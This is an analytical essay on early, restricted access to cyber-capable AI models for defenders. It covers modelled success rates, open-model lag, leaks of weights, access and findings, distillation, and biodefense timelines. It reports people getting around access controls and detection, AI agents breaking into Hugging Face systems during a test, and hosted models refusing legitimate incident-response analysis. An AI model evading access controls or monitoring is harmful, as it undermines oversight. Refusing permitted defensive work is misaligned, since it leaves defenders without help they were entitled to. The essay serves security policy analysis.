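Helping defenders work faster can be better than lengthening the window. With a 90-day window against the faster attackers, the chance of success is 34%. Doubling the window to 180 days raises it to 42%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 54%. In a harsher example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an endless one would succeed at most 11.1% of the time.

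Assuming that defenders have the same chance of finishing each day makes short windows look better than they are, because some defenders then finish on the first day, before anyone could have found, patched and tested anything. If nobody can finish in the first 30 days and the same daily chance applies afterwards, a 30-day window never succeeds. A 90-day window's chance of success falls from 42% to 29% against the slower attackers, and from 34% to 21% against the faster ones.

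The value of 2.5 for $\mu$ may also be too high, at least for volunteer projects. At most about 39% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had a known patch on 2 November, 164 days later. On Commey's assumptions, that implies a rate of about 1.1 a year, less than half the value in the table. A 90-day window would then succeed 21% of the time against the slower attackers and 17% against the faster ones. These figures count patches as soon as they are released, even if users haven't installed them.

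In Commey's fuller comparison of release policies, the best window is 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. The figure also reflects benefits besides the head start, such as delaying misuse by small-time attackers.

### How far behind open models are

Nobody has measured how long attackers take to find a substitute, but researchers do measure how far open models trail closed ones. They count the time between an open model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to a general index of ability and puts GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

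The gap is somewhat longer on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has only a few such networks, so it gives this result less weight. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

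In a newer result from *Open-weight models*, the research organization Epoch AI's running list of its studies, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, compared with about three months in a study from October 2025. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but none of these results puts open models a full year behind.

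The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from its own tasks, so doubling it would not be justified.

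### Why the lag isn't the attacker's waiting time

Commey objects to converting a four-month lag between two release dates into $\lambda = 3$ and reading the answer off the table. The time an attacker needs to get a usable substitute can be much shorter or much longer than that lag.

The window is shorter for attackers who can steal weights, copy a hosted model or misuse a rival one instead of waiting for a free download. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that GPT-5.5 scored close to Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so only attackers who could get around them could use it as a substitute.

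Attackers who can download a model but can't run it would need longer to use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than most petty criminals have, although they could rent computing power or wait for a smaller model. They would also have to connect the model to hacking tools and find targets. A state agency probably already has the chips and the staff.

The answer also depends on whether an attacker wants to find flaws or write exploits. Z.ai claims on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the best score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to baeke.info (2026). If those results hold up, GLM-5.3 could serve as a substitute when an attacker wants to find flaws, but not when the attacker needs the model to write difficult exploits. Defenders'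 head start would then end earlier for finding flaws than for writing exploits.

Another complication applies only to developers of open models. If Heron is the best open model but six months behind the closed ones, a hosted model just as good has been available since about September 2026. Attackers who can misuse hosted models could therefore use an equally good one before the window opened on 1 March 2027. The window can still delay attackers who need weights without safeguards, but the lag between open and closed models is little help in predicting when the next open model as good as Heron will appear.

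Even if the average wait were four months, the actual wait could vary a lot. Under Commey's assumption of a constant daily chance, attackers with a four-month average have a 22% chance of finding a substitute within the first 30 days. Actual releases come on particular dates, so a developer who knows that a rival plans to publish in May can estimate the wait better from that plan than from an average.

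### Windows that developers have used

Mythos Preview probably had the longest period of restricted access of any strong cyber model. That period is usually dated from its restricted launch on 7 April 2026 to the public release of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model with safeguards, on 9 June, 63 days later. On 22 May, only Anthropic and about 50 partners still had access to Mythos Preview.

The 63 days weren't a full defender window, because the public then got a different, safeguarded model and Mythos Preview's weights stayed private. Within a week of the public release, the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both offline for every customer, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article, says the order restricted access to citizens and Anthropic itself then suspended Fable 5. The suspension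 applied to defenders too, so it gave them no extra time with the models.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 comes closest so far to a defender window that ended in open weights. On 14 August 2026 the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time it would test and strengthen its safety controls and give selected security partners tiered access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai has since published the weights, but SemiAnalysis reported that people could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid services before then, so Z.ai had not reserved the model for defenders.

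| Model | Interval | Who could use the model meanwhile | What came at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | None | Not applicable | Weights, on the day of announcement |
| Kimi K3 | 11 days | The public, hosted | Weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 days planned | The public, hosted, with a separate program for security partners | Weights |
| GPT-6 Cyber | About two weeks | Vetted defenders, hosted | Comparable hosted models with guardrails |
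| Mythos Preview | 63 days | Glasswing partners, hosted | Claude Fable 5, hosted with safeguards |
| GPT-2 | 264 days | The public, in smaller versions | Weights of the largest version |

Every interval here is shorter than the 84 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated for a single flaw, except the interval for GPT-2, which was far too weak to help with hacking.

Z.ai's two weeks look especially short given the number of flaws it reported. Working with Chinese security teams, the company reported 2,436 flaws across 269 projects. Around the time of the launch, 53 were public and 2,383 were still under embargo, according to baeke.info. Maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish the embargoed ones before the weights came out. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September could look for the same flaws with the model that had found them.

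The two weeks may still have been useful. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes them as a period for safety evaluation with vetted partners, who can test a model far faster than maintainers can repair 269 projects. In the same article, Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, warns that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article also suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, citing Kimi K3's weaker results in the joint British and American test.

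### Too short to protect, or longer than the secret

A two-week window is too short for almost any protection that depends on a new patch, but some defenders could use it to correct bad settings or update their own servers.

Thirty days is still too short for phones. According to the estimates in the weekly game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to ship one patch, and users need another nine to install it everywhere, for a total of roughly 134 days. A 90-day window would leave less than three weeks for installation, and Heron's 122-day window would close before the last phones had updated. Commey's average of 146 days for deployment is close to the 134-day total, but both figures rest on assumptions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

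Lengthening the window eventually adds very little. With attackers who need four months on average, the chance of success reaches nine tenths of its maximum after about 153 days. With attackers who need just over a year, it takes about 244 days. Against the faster group, the first month adds 17 percentage points to the chance of success, while the month after day 168 adds little more than one.

For software that people have to update, these calculations suggest a window of about four to six months, and 30 or 90 days would usually be too short. A longer window makes sense only if there is good reason to think attackers will have no substitute for most of a year, and current open-model lags are little evidence of that. Any chance of a leak adds to $\lambda$ and shortens the useful period further.

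The right length also depends on which attackers the developer hopes to delay. Even a 30-day window is too long if the main concern is a state that already has an equivalent model, because withholding the weights would not delay it. A developer mainly worried about small-time criminals, who have few substitutes, can justify a longer window.

A particular flaw can also become known before the window ends. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits. They did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do the same with the photo code without using Heron. If the volunteers put their corrected code in a public repository in March 2027, attackers could start work on an exploit weeks before the first phone is safe and more than three months before the window ends.

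## Leaks during the window

When the volunteers publish their corrected photo code, they reveal the flaw without breaking any promise. A window can also lose its value if a defender breaks a promise or an outsider gets in. Four things can leak: the model's weights, access to the model, its capability, and the defenders' findings.

| What escapes | How it happens | Whether anyone can reverse it | What limits it |
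|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone copies the file | No | Fewer copies, slow outgoing connections |
| Access | An outsider uses an insider's way in | Yes, by closing the account, except for what the outsider has already produced | Strong logins, monitoring |
| Capability | A rival trains its own model on the answers | Not for answers it has already collected | Usage limits, spotting linked accounts |
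| Findings | A recipient passes on a report, or an attacker studies a patch | No, but the finding loses its value as people install the fix | Fewer recipients per report, fast installation |

### Leaked weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to a leaked copy on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already shared them too widely for that to work.

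In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but not reverse it.

Miqu is the closer parallel to a defender window because the customer received the model before the public did. Both models were weak by 2026 standards, so these cases are evidence of how models leak, but not of how much damage a leaked cyber model would do.

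If a developer already plans to publish a model's weights, a leak makes them public early. If someone posts Heron's weights on day 20, defenders lose the remaining 102 days of their head start. A leak of Mythos Preview's weights would be worse for Anthropic, because it never intended to publish them.

The size of a model's weights helps protect them from theft. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Commey, so at one byte each its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from its servers to 10 megabits a second, copying the weights takes about 26 days. The same connection can still carry roughly 200,000 words of answers a second, so defenders wouldn't notice the limit. The developer can enforce this limit only while the weights stay on servers it controls. A defender with its own copy would have to limit its own outgoing traffic, and a smaller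 model would take much less time to steal.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented leak of access involved Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents its reporters had seen.

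An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access through the environment of an outside vendor that helps develop its models. The company had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. CBS News dates the confirmation to the day after Bloomberg's story, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the intruders before then.

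The remaining details come from Bloomberg's source. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays the source's claims that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group could also use other unreleased models. The source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim of access is well supported. The claim that the group did nothing harmful is harder to check. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group reportedly used the model for tasks such as building simple websites. But SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, so its restraint is weak evidence of good intentions.

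According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed by late April whether it had revoked the group's access or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. Punto Informatico's *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?*, an Italian article from June, reports that the group lost access after about two weeks. If that is right, outsiders had access to the model for more than a fifth of the 63 days before Anthropic released a public successor.

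A more serious claim followed in June. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a single unnamed person as saying that the White House restricted Anthropic's newer models partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The suspicion is unconfirmed, but access by such a group would matter far more than access by hobbyists building websites.

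The April incident came through a vendor and not, as far as anyone has reported, through a defender in Project Glasswing. Heron's developer could vet its sixty defenders perfectly and still have a leak through a testing firm that it doesn't think of as a recipient, so identity checks have to cover those firms too.

Intruders who use a hosted model through an account don't get a copy of it, so closing the account ends their access. They would still have anything they had already made with it, such as two weeks' worth of exploits. The provider therefore also needs records of what the account was used for, which it could use to warn the makers of the affected software.

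### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of what a model can do without stealing anything from the server. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This process, called distillation, is also a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. Developers object when a competitor does it to their models without permission.

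In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the companies got around its ban on commercial use in China through resellers, one of which ran tens of thousands of accounts at once.

Anthropic then made a larger accusation. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, it said operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Euronext (2026). The exchanges focused on software engineering and carrying out long tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the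 largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Both skills are useful for finding and exploiting flaws. A later Tom's Hardware headline, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, gave a higher figure for Alibaba of 151 million training queries.

These are allegations by a competitor that was asking the government for help. Even if every number is right, the numbers measure how many questions and answers were exchanged, not how much skill Alibaba's models gained. Anthropic said that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner, but that claim isn't evidence that anyone copied Mythos Preview itself, which only selected organizations could use at the time.

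A provider could miss such a campaign because the traffic from each account can look normal. Spread evenly, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days and 25,000 accounts come to about 26 a day per account, which is as many as an ordinary programmer might send. The provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of new customers asking similar questions. It also can't get back answers it has already sent. The law may not help much either, since current US export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026).

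Suspicious use is easier to spot during a defender window because the developer knows its sixty customers. It can ask why a phone maker is sending a million questions about subjects unrelated to phones. But legitimate scanning also takes many requests, so high volume alone is weak evidence of misuse, and a strict usage limit would slow down the defenders with the most code to check.

A planned open release also makes copying less attractive. If a rival spent the first 45 days of Heron's window collecting its answers, it would have 77 days left to train a model on them and use it before Heron's weights became free to download. Most rivals would probably wait for the weights. An attacker who needs the capability in May might not wait, but would more likely use a copy of some other hosted model.

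### Leaked findings

A leaked report on the missing check in the photo code would be more immediately useful to an attacker than a leaked account. The report may be a single page with a working exploit attached. The attacker can use it without Heron or any other AI model, so closing accounts doesn't help.

There can be many such reports. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's open-source program alone had 4,458 reported findings without a known patch. Anthropic and the maintainers know about each one, and sometimes an outside reviewer does too. If Heron's defenders find 3,000 serious flaws and five organizations need to know about each, 15,000 copies of those reports could leak.

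Some of the vulnerabilities found during the window could be extremely sensitive. The US government arranged a test in which Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to an official cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). No outsider broke in, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained the results could skip the search for those vulnerabilities.

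The developer can reduce the damage from any one leak by sending each organization only the flaws it can fix, keeping exploits separate from written descriptions, and not building a master list. A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle makes a master list harder to avoid, because it must collect reports in one place to combine duplicates. Punishing the culprit does little to protect information that has already leaked, as Microsoft found when it expelled the partner behind its 2012 leak.

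A leaked finding eventually becomes useless to attackers, but only as people install the fix. In March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw used by EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had kept for years. An anonymous group published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

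A patch can leak a finding even if every recipient keeps quiet. Anyone who compares the corrected photo code with the old version can spot the missing check. Turning the flaw into an exploit takes more work, but Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox suggests that this step already takes little effort with current open models.

The harm depends on how long users take to install the patch after it becomes visible. Suppose the volunteers publish their patch on 12 March, as soon as they finish writing it, and an attacker needs a week to build an exploit. A phone that updates on 1 May is then exposed for 43 days. If the volunteers keep the code private until 12 April, when the phone makers are ready to ship it, the same phone is exposed for 12 days.

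Keeping the code private means fewer people can review the change and catch mistakes. Volunteers who normally do everything in public may not have a private place to work. They could hide the fix among many routine changes, but this is probably less effective than it used to be because a model can read all of the changes quickly. Automatic updates are better protection where device makers can offer them.

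Announcing a window draws more attention to patches. Once Heron's developer names its sixty defenders, attackers know whose public code to watch from 1 March and can suspect that an unexplained fix closes a serious flaw. The developer could keep the list private, at least until the window ends, but outsiders would then find it harder to object to the choice of defenders.

### Hosting the model or handing out copies

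Hosted access is the safer way to run a defender window because the defenders never hold the weights, and a leak of the weights can't be undone. If each of sixty defenders gets a copy of Heron, the weights are only as safe as the worst-protected of their networks. Under hosted access, a thief who breaks into that network gets a login instead, and the developer can cancel it and see how the thief used it.

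This safety requires defenders to send code, system settings or records of an attack to another company, which is a problem for those with secrets to protect. A defence contractor may not be allowed to send the material at all.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers and identify stolen credentials. According to Commey, hosted models from unnamed providers refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own computers, which also kept the records away from any outside company.

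This was one incident, and nobody repeated the investigation with a hosted model that refused less often. A trusted-access program could have solved the problem of refusals without solving the problem of confidentiality. Still, an organization under attack has good reasons not to send its stolen passwords to another company.

Providers have tried to make hosted access more acceptable. They often keep customers' requests for a time to investigate misuse, and Punto Informatico gives the period for Anthropic's Fable 5 as 30 days. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that monitors automatically for misuse without storing the requests (zero data retention). This removes one store of secrets that could be stolen. However, the requests still have to reach Anthropic's servers,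 and a provider that doesn't store them has less evidence to examine if it discovers a leak three weeks later.

Hosted access can also stop suddenly, as it did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US order in June 2026. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users of the older Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. A defender with a copy of the weights would not have had to stop using the model.

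Commey suggests two arrangements for defenders who can't use an ordinary hosted service. One is a vetted model that runs inside the defender's own network without becoming public. The other is an emergency mode on the provider's servers, which identified responders can use for a particular case, in an isolated workspace with logs that nobody can alter undetected. The emergency mode protects the weights better but still requires the defender to send its records outside its network.

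Heron's developer could combine these options. Perhaps three of its sixty defenders handle material that can't leave their buildings. If only those three get copies, on machines the developer has inspected, the weights could leak from three extra places instead of sixty. An older open model would also be enough for many urgent jobs, as it was for Hugging Face, and using one puts no new weights at risk.

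### Reach against secrecy

An illustration with an invented leak rate gives a rough idea of how much risk extra defenders add. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance per year of leaking the model in a form that attackers can use, and that recipients leak independently of one another. The chance of at least one leak among $N$ recipients in a 168-day window is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,N \times 168/365}.$$

This is about 21% for 50 recipients and about 60% for 200, roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after its June expansion.

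A leak gives attackers another route to a substitute, and Commey sums the rates of an attacker's independent routes to get the total rate $\lambda$. Leaks add about 0.5 a year to $\lambda$ with 50 recipients and 2 a year with 200. The table applies these rates to the formula for a successful window, assuming defenders take 146 days on average to deploy protection ($\mu = 2.5$).

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in 168 days | Success with faster attackers ($\lambda = 3$ before leaks) | Success with slower attackers ($\lambda = 0.95$ before leaks) |
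|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks ignored | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| 50 | 21% | 39% | 53% |
| 200 | 60% | 32% | 42% |

A leak matters less against the faster attackers because they would probably have found a substitute soon anyway. When the number of recipients rises from 50 to 200, defenders lose 7 percentage points against the faster attackers and 11 against the slower group. Secrecy therefore matters most for a model with no close rival.

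The table holds the defenders' speed and coverage fixed, so it understates the benefit of admitting more recipients. Against the faster attackers, the extra 150 recipients make up for the added risk of a leak if they either cut the average time to deploy protection from 146 days to about 110 or raise the share of important systems that the group can protect by a little more than a fifth, for example from 50% to 61%. They could easily do that if they were more browser makers and operating system developers, but probably not if they were companies that merely use the same software.

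Admitting some organizations later also reduces the risk. If the extra 150 join only for the last 60 of the 168 days, the chance of a leak falls from 60% to 38%. Late admission suits organizations that mainly have to install other people's patches, since most of those patches won't exist in the first weeks.

Nobody has measured the real leak rate, and 1% could be far too low or too high. A recipient might be one volunteer with one account or a bank with thousands of employees. If 500 people at an organization use the model, a 1% yearly rate means each of them has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of leaking it in a year, which seems optimistic. But most leaks of access wouldn't give attackers a substitute they could use for long.

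The risk of a leak probably isn't constant during the window. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on its first day, when defenders had hardly started. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was in effect a challenge to break in. If publicity attracts attempts at the start of a window, leaks will tend to come early and do more damage than a constant risk would imply. One breach may also expose several recipients, for instance if twenty of them use the same contractor, so the number of recipients is a poor guide to the number of weak points.

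### Whether leaks are inevitable

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, said the Mythos Preview leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people across the admitted companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. His reasoning holds over a long enough period. If each of 200 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year is 87%.

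Lindner concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That is plausible, since a state can also recruit a contractor, but the group's access doesn't prove it. The group reportedly had a member with inside access, and an intelligence service may not have had one. The White House's later suspicion is consistent with Lindner's guess but doesn't confirm it.

A window would still be useful even if a leak were certain. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) argues that the incident weakened the case for a head start but didn't entirely defeat it. A handful of people using a hosted model through a contractor can't share it with every criminal who wants it, because the extra traffic would make them easier to catch. Most attackers were no better off in late April 2026 than before the leak.

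Suppose the developer notices most leaks quickly, so that only one in ten gives attackers a lasting substitute. A window with 200 recipients then succeeds about 41% of the time against the faster attackers, compared with 39% for a window with 50 recipients whose leaks all count. If hosting the model instead of distributing copies makes that difference, the developer can admit four times as many defenders at slightly lower risk.

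This reply holds for leaked access but not for leaked weights, which one person can post for everyone. It is also weaker for leaks that nobody notices. Hobbyists tend to tell someone about a stolen login, but well-resourced attackers, who can do the most with it, are the most likely to use it quietly for months. Heron's developer would therefore learn little from a window with no reported leaks unless it had looked for them by checking unusual logins with the account holders and comparing each defender's requests with the work that defender had agreed to do.

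## Early access for biodefense

So far Heron's defenders have only looked for flaws in software. Suppose the tests in January 2027 also show that Heron can help with hazardous work in biology, so Heron's developer gives early access to a biodefense agency, a vaccine developer and a public-health laboratory. They get the same 122 days as the browser maker, but a vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a patch takes to reach phones.

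OpenAI already makes a similar argument for a head start in biology. Its action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026), aims to build the strongest defensive uses of AI with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm. The plan relies on hosted access, which OpenAI can narrow or revoke, and sets no date for a wider release.

### Uses for a head start

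The agency could start by assessing which threats Heron makes easier. It might compare what people with different levels of training can plan with and without the model. A first answer could take a few weeks, about as long as the 30 days the US executive order allows for government review. But the answer helps only once someone acts on it, perhaps by postponing the release or watching for a kind of outbreak that had seemed unlikely.

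The public-health laboratory could work on DNA screening and outbreak detection. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the order and the customer to avoid supplying material for a dangerous organism. OpenAI suggests using AI to detect outbreaks early by looking for unusual patterns in clinical, genetic, agricultural and environmental data.

The vaccine developer could start developing countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The results so far are encouraging, but only for the earliest steps of development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports that the hosted model Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is often the first step towards a drug. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic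 calls typical.

One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which can cause deadly outbreaks. Anthropic reports that Claude's best design attached ten times more strongly than the best competition entries. But the Nipah comparison excludes an entry that targeted a different part of the protein and did about as well as Claude's.

A protein that attaches to its target still needs much more work before it can become a treatment. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in an interview carried by Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that the final test "is still and will be for a while in real lab work". Arab48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026) cites an August review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which found that most projects led by specialist AI drug companies hadn't yet reached human trials. The same article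 says American and European regulators still require the usual evidence when a developer has used AI.

### How long protection takes

The official target for vaccines, called the 100 Days Mission, is to have one ready for its first authorization and for large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed the target in 2021, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has also adopted it.

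No program has come close for a new disease. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. That was exceptionally fast, since vaccines often take about ten years. A year after the authorization, a little over half of people worldwide had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

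| Protection | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 test in the United States | Published genome to first authorization | 24 days |
| The same test, working in most state laboratories | Published genome to a fix for faulty kits | About 7 weeks |
| Vaccine, under the 100 Days Mission | Recognized threat to first authorization | 100 days (target) |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Published genome to British authorization | 326 days |
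| COVID-19 vaccination | Published genome to a first dose for just over half the world | About 23 months |
| US rules on screening DNA orders | Presidential order to planned start | About 18 months |
| US wastewater monitoring | Launch to first public national figures | About 17 months |

The screening rules would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. They were due to start on 26 April 2025, but nine days later the president ordered officials to revise or replace them. Early access to a model wouldn't have prevented that delay.

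Better design tools wouldn't have shortened the schedule for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine much either. Moderna settled on the design on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome came out. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the large trial started on 27 July, and the US regulator authorized the vaccine on 18 December. A model that produced the same design instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome's release and authorization. The last 144 of those days, from the start of the large trial to authorization, were longer than Heron's entire window.

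Suppose the vaccine developer already knows on 1 March 2027 which disease to work on. If it meets the 100-day target, the first authorization comes on 9 June, 22 days before Heron's weights are released. At the speed of the first COVID-19 vaccine, authorization comes on 21 January 2028, nearly seven months after the release. In both cases, people still have to be vaccinated after authorization.

In practice the developer probably wouldn't know which disease to choose. The volunteers can search the photo code in March because the code already exists, but work on the specific vaccine needed usually starts when someone recognizes an outbreak. Before then, the most useful work is preparation, such as developing and storing candidate vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause outbreaks.

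Two outbreaks of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, show how much time preparation can save. When Uganda declared an outbreak in September 2022, the first doses of a candidate vaccine took 79 days to arrive, and the outbreak ended before a trial could start. In 2025, a trial started four days after the outbreak was declared because the doses and trial plan were ready. The vaccine was still unproven, so preparation allowed testing to start sooner but did not guarantee protection.

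A head start could therefore help even if it ends long before a vaccine is ready. If the vaccine developer starts useful work 122 days earlier, and nothing else delays that work, the vaccine arrives 122 days earlier whether the project takes one year or five. The developer can also keep using Heron after the weights are released. But if the project is waiting for a factory or a trial, the head start may save no time.

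Attackers also have to work with real materials. OpenAI writes that "biology is physical" to explain why progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. Turning a downloaded model into an outbreak therefore takes time, which defenders can use after the release. They can't know how much time they have, because an attacker's preparations may stay hidden until people fall ill.

In the four to six months suggested for software, defenders could assess the model, plan a response and perhaps improve detection somewhat, but they couldn't develop, test and distribute a new vaccine. A developer who waits only that long before publishing a model that is dangerous in biology can't count on vaccines to make the release safe.

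### Why a biological weakness has no patch

The patch for the photo code is identical on every phone, costs almost nothing to copy and can be sent overnight. If it breaks something, the phone maker can send another. A vaccine has to be manufactured, stored and given to one person at a time. Regulators want strong evidence that it is safe because most of the people who receive it are healthy. Some people will refuse it, and its protection may fade or the virus may change.

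OpenAI's plan mentions better masks, cleaner indoor air and infection control, which work against many diseases, including unknown ones. They are the nearest equivalent to two-factor authentication, which helps protect accounts even when no one knows the particular flaw. Early access could help officials decide which buildings most need better ventilation, but someone would still have to buy and install the equipment.

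The findings are also harder to handle. A report on the missing check is of little use to an attacker once nearly every phone has the patch, but a finding about what makes a disease more dangerous may remain useful to attackers for decades. There is also no maintainer to send it to. If the agency finds ten ways in which Heron makes an attack easier and can address only two, the other eight have to stay secret, with no obvious end date.

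The agency may therefore want to learn no more than it needs for its decision. It could stop once it establishes that Heron removes an important obstacle, without working out every step that follows. This makes the assessment less certain, because a plausible plan from a model may not work in a laboratory. But testing the plan could create the danger the agency is trying to prevent. The approved uses under OpenAI's plan exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread.

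*Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI's application page for the scheme, encourages teams to share findings early and favours projects with clear plans for distributing their results. The action plan promises publication only where it doesn't create information hazards (knowledge that could help someone cause harm). A team could often meet both aims by releasing a finished detection tool but withholding the examples used to test it, though this secrecy would make it harder for other scientists to check whether the tool works.

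### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. They wanted to find out whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*.

On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it was working on a way to give the full information to people with a legitimate need for it, such as public-health officials watching for dangerous changes in the virus.

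Nobody got such a system working in time. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva concluded that it would be better to delay the papers and publish them in full than to publish shortened versions quickly. The advisory board considered revised papers on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to back full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

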